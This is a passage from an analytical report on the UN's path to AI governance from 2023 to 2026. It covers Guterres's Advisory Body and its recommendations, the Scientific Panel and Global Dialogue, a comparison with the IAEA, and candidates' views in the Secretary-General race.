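Guterres launched the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, whom the UN had picked from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served for twelve months in a personal capacity, so they could make proposals their governments disliked, though governments didn't have to follow them.

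The United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the three subjects Guterres gave the body: the international governance of AI, a shared understanding of its risks, and ways to use it for the UN's development goals. He wanted preliminary recommendations by the end of the year. The body's work would then inform negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital technology that he had promoted in June.

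He mentioned neither an agency nor the IAEA at the launch, and he described the danger differently than before. In June he had relayed the comparison with nuclear war, and in July he had told the Security Council about "existential risks". In October he spoke "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios" and listed disinformation, discrimination, surveillance and fraud. He also worried that a handful of companies and countries held most of the expertise. He gave no reason for the change, but he may have wanted a group from 33 countries to begin with harms that all its members recognised.

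The Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024, and the United Nations (2024) presented it as the blueprint for a "globally inclusive and distributed architecture" for governing AI. "Distributed" already suggests several institutions sharing the work. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* makes seven recommendations:

1. an international scientific panel on AI
2. a policy dialogue between governments
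3. an exchange for AI standards
4. a network to help countries build up their own expertise
5. a global fund for AI
6. a global framework for AI data
7. an AI office within the UN Secretariat

An international agency is not among them. The Advisory Body discussed the idea in its reflections on institutional models, just before the conclusion of its report, in a passage headed "An international AI agency?" The closest it came to recommending a new institution was the office it proposed within the Secretariat, the UN's existing staff.

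The way the report divides up the problem partly explains this. It describes three kinds of gap in existing arrangements: representation, coordination and implementation. An inspectorate would do little to give excluded countries a say in AI policy or to stop initiatives from overlapping. It might help with implementation, but only after governments had agreed on what to implement.

### What governments agreed to build

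Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact at a UN summit in September 2024, a few days after the report came out. In it, they agreed to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance, which correspond to the first two of the Advisory Body's recommendations. The General Assembly established both by resolution in August 2025.

In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, credit the report with helping to create the two bodies. They add that their group had proposed an international panel to the Advisory Body, so they have some stake in the panel's importance.

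The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize and is known for her work on online disinformation. Their backgrounds match the two subjects of Guterres's 2023 press conference, the developers' warning and the lies on social media. Bengio also co-wrote Ho and colleagues' 2023 proposal for an international AI organisation, but the panel has a much narrower job than the organisation they proposed.

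Guterres released the Independent Scientific Panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he said that the report was going to every government and that the Panel was meant to separate "science from slop". He told reporters, "We can no longer say we did not know", and concluded from the report that the longer governments went without common rules, the less influence they and their citizens would have over AI.

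Hickok and colleagues describe the report as evidence of an urgent need for guardrails. They highlight human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. These are their group's own priorities, which may have influenced their selection. These concerns are much closer to the present harms Guterres stressed in 2023 than to extinction.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, an initiative on the environmental effects of AI, a network for building countries' AI expertise and a global fund for AI there. The Advisory Body had also recommended the network and the fund, so at least four of its seven recommendations have now been carried out or announced.

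Guterres offered the Security Council three models in July 2023, and the Panel most resembles the one that demands the least of governments, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The table compares the new bodies with the IAEA on four functions. It also lists what Guterres asked for in November 2026.

| Function | IAEA | UN bodies for AI | Guterres's requests, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
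| Assessing evidence | Its own measurements, samples and inspection records | The Scientific Panel assesses evidence for all governments | Common methods to evaluate risks |
| Setting standards | Publishes nuclear safety standards | The Global Dialogue discusses rules but does not make them | Common baselines for frontier AI |
| Inspecting | Inspectors check governments' declarations | None | Common methods to verify risks, and independent oversight |
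| Enforcing | Reports breaches to the Security Council | None | Accountability for companies, with no stated penalties |

The Panel comes closest to matching the IAEA on evidence, but it has no inspectors. While a nuclear inspector can weigh a container, the Panel depends heavily on what developers choose to disclose about the newest commercial systems.

The IAEA's lead on enforcement is smaller than the table implies. At an event in April 2026, Daniel Poneman asked the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, what could back up its inspections now that the Security Council was so divided. Poneman said the Council had not passed a sanctions resolution of this kind since 2017. Grossi replied that the Security Council's old consensus on Iran and North Korea "is gone" and that he expects it to act case by case, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *2026 UN Secretary-General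 Candidates Series*. An AI agency that reported violations to the Security Council would have the same weakness, and two of the Security Council's permanent members, the United States and China, are the leading AI powers.

### "Three existential threats"

By September 2026 Guterres was himself calling AI an existential threat, a phrase he had attributed to scientists and experts in June 2023. According to *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), a UN News report republished by Global Issues, he told reporters on 16 September that the world faced "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities.

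He was probably still using it in the UN's looser sense. He put inequality in the same list, and although inequality can ruin a great many lives, it is hard to see how it would end humanity. The UN's account of the press conference doesn't include a comparison with nuclear war either. He was clearly giving AI more attention, though. It took up nearly half of his remarks, compared with four sentences of his prepared speech in 2023.

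AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reports that Guterres also referred to concerns from those on the front lines of AI that its development "is racing ahead of our understanding". He now used the label "existential" himself, but part of his case for it still came from developers, as it had three years earlier.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for slower development, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to press ahead. Guterres did not reject a pause, but said that voluntary pauses would fail if only a few countries took part. He warned of "a race to the bottom on AI safety", in which each competitor drops precautions because its rivals have. This is a stronger argument for international rules than the size of the danger alone, because a country that could make itself safe by regulating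 its own companies would not need the UN.

Six days later, in his last address to the General Assembly, he urged world leaders to regulate AI, end wars, act on climate change and overhaul the UN's institutions (Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*).

President Trump had played down the risk of AI shortly before Guterres spoke on 16 September, according to the headline of CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). That month Trump also hosted American technology executives who agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. An AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), described American regulators as unlikely to step in and international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

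The one real advantage of a voluntary national code is that companies can start following it at once. In 2023, Guterres himself preferred non-binding norms for most of AI. But an American code places no duties on Chinese developers, and a company can abandon it when a rival pulls ahead. Guterres and Washington therefore disagree less about whether rules should be binding than about which countries they should cover and who should check compliance.

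### A framework within a year

Guterres made his most specific request on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. According to The Express Tribune, he gave Member States a year to draw up a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" that would include every country and have credible, independent oversight. He said they could start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

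The term "principles-based" fits Guterres's doubts in 2023 about fixed norms, which he expected to become outdated quickly. A principle such as testing a model before release can apply to several generations of models, but somebody still has to decide what counts as passing.

The next day he repeated the request to the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to use the Panel and the Global Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He said the companies must also be accountable, because "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable".

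People who propose an IAEA for AI usually want it to provide verification and independent oversight. Guterres was more specific about the tasks than he had been in 2023, but he did not say which institution would carry them out. A new agency could do the verifying, as could national regulators that accepted one another's tests or private auditors working to a common standard.

Neither his July remarks on the Panel nor the reports of his Bridgetown and Security Council speeches mention the IAEA. He came closest on 24 November, when he listed aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that people trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account". Two of his three models from July 2023 were the UN's aviation and nuclear agencies, so he was still making the comparison but no longer naming the agencies. In June 2023 he had used nuclear war to convey how dangerous AI might be,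 whereas he now used nuclear energy as an example of a dangerous technology that governments had learned to manage.

He did raise nuclear weapons that day, but as something AI might affect directly. He said that connecting AI to the systems that command them would be "a recipe for catastrophe", and that only humans should be able to decide to use them. The rest of his speech covered AI-assisted targeting, falsehoods that make peace harder to negotiate, and a race between companies and states that is straining supplies of energy, water and minerals.

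One year is very little time for the UN, judging by its record. Governments took 22 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first Global Dialogue, a meeting that makes no binding decisions. Progress on autonomous weapons has been slower. Guterres wanted governments to agree on a binding ban by 2026, but in November of that year he was still asking them to start negotiations.

### The search for a successor

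The deadline Guterres proposed falls in November 2027, after he leaves office. In Barbados, he said he would advise his successor that proper control of AI was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".

On 16 September, one candidate, Ivonne A-Baki, called for governments to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version of an AFP interview. A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated, argued that a third world war would be more dangerous than earlier ones because AI would add to the nuclear threat, and that the United States and China had to reach an agreement. In her quoted words, she asks humanity to give up nuclear weapons and regulate AI. She does not say what regulating AI like a weapon would involve, or propose an agency to do it.

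Grossi, who runs the agency that Guterres once held up as a model, is also a candidate for Secretary-General, but he is much less enthusiastic about an AI agency. *Renewing the Promise* (Grossi, 2025), his statement of what he would do in the post, does not mention AI. At the Council on Foreign Relations in April 2026, he praised specialised organisations with a clear mandate, such as those for civil aviation, shipping and telecommunications, and said the world needed more of them. He noted that people were asking for one on AI, but said only that AI was "a bigger debate than that".

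In July Grossi was blunter. He told the Russian state news agency that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance, as RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) reports. He said algorithms were so complex that nobody could take in everything happening in Russia, China and the United States, lump it together and pretend to govern it. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, and wanted to work with the leading companies to obtain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

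The headline has Grossi opposing global control of AI, which goes somewhat further than his quoted words. His "common criteria" and "minimum guarantees" are close to the common baselines Guterres requested in November. The main difference is over a single worldwide system, and Grossi's doubts about that should be taken seriously because he knows better than most what it takes to run one. The comparison with Rosatom is less convincing. The IAEA can work with Rosatom because Russia has a safeguards agreement with it, but no government has yet signed anything similar for its AI companies.

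Neither A-Baki nor Grossi is among the favourites. To win the Security Council's recommendation, a candidate needs at least nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). The Council held its tenth informal ballot on 30 November, and the results leaked. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, had eleven votes in favour and four against, including two from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour and five against, only one of them from a permanent member. Grossi had seven in favour and eight against, including three from permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

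On 4 December the Council still had no candidate to recommend to the General Assembly. Some diplomats speculated that one of Guterres's deputies might have to run the UN as caretaker from January.
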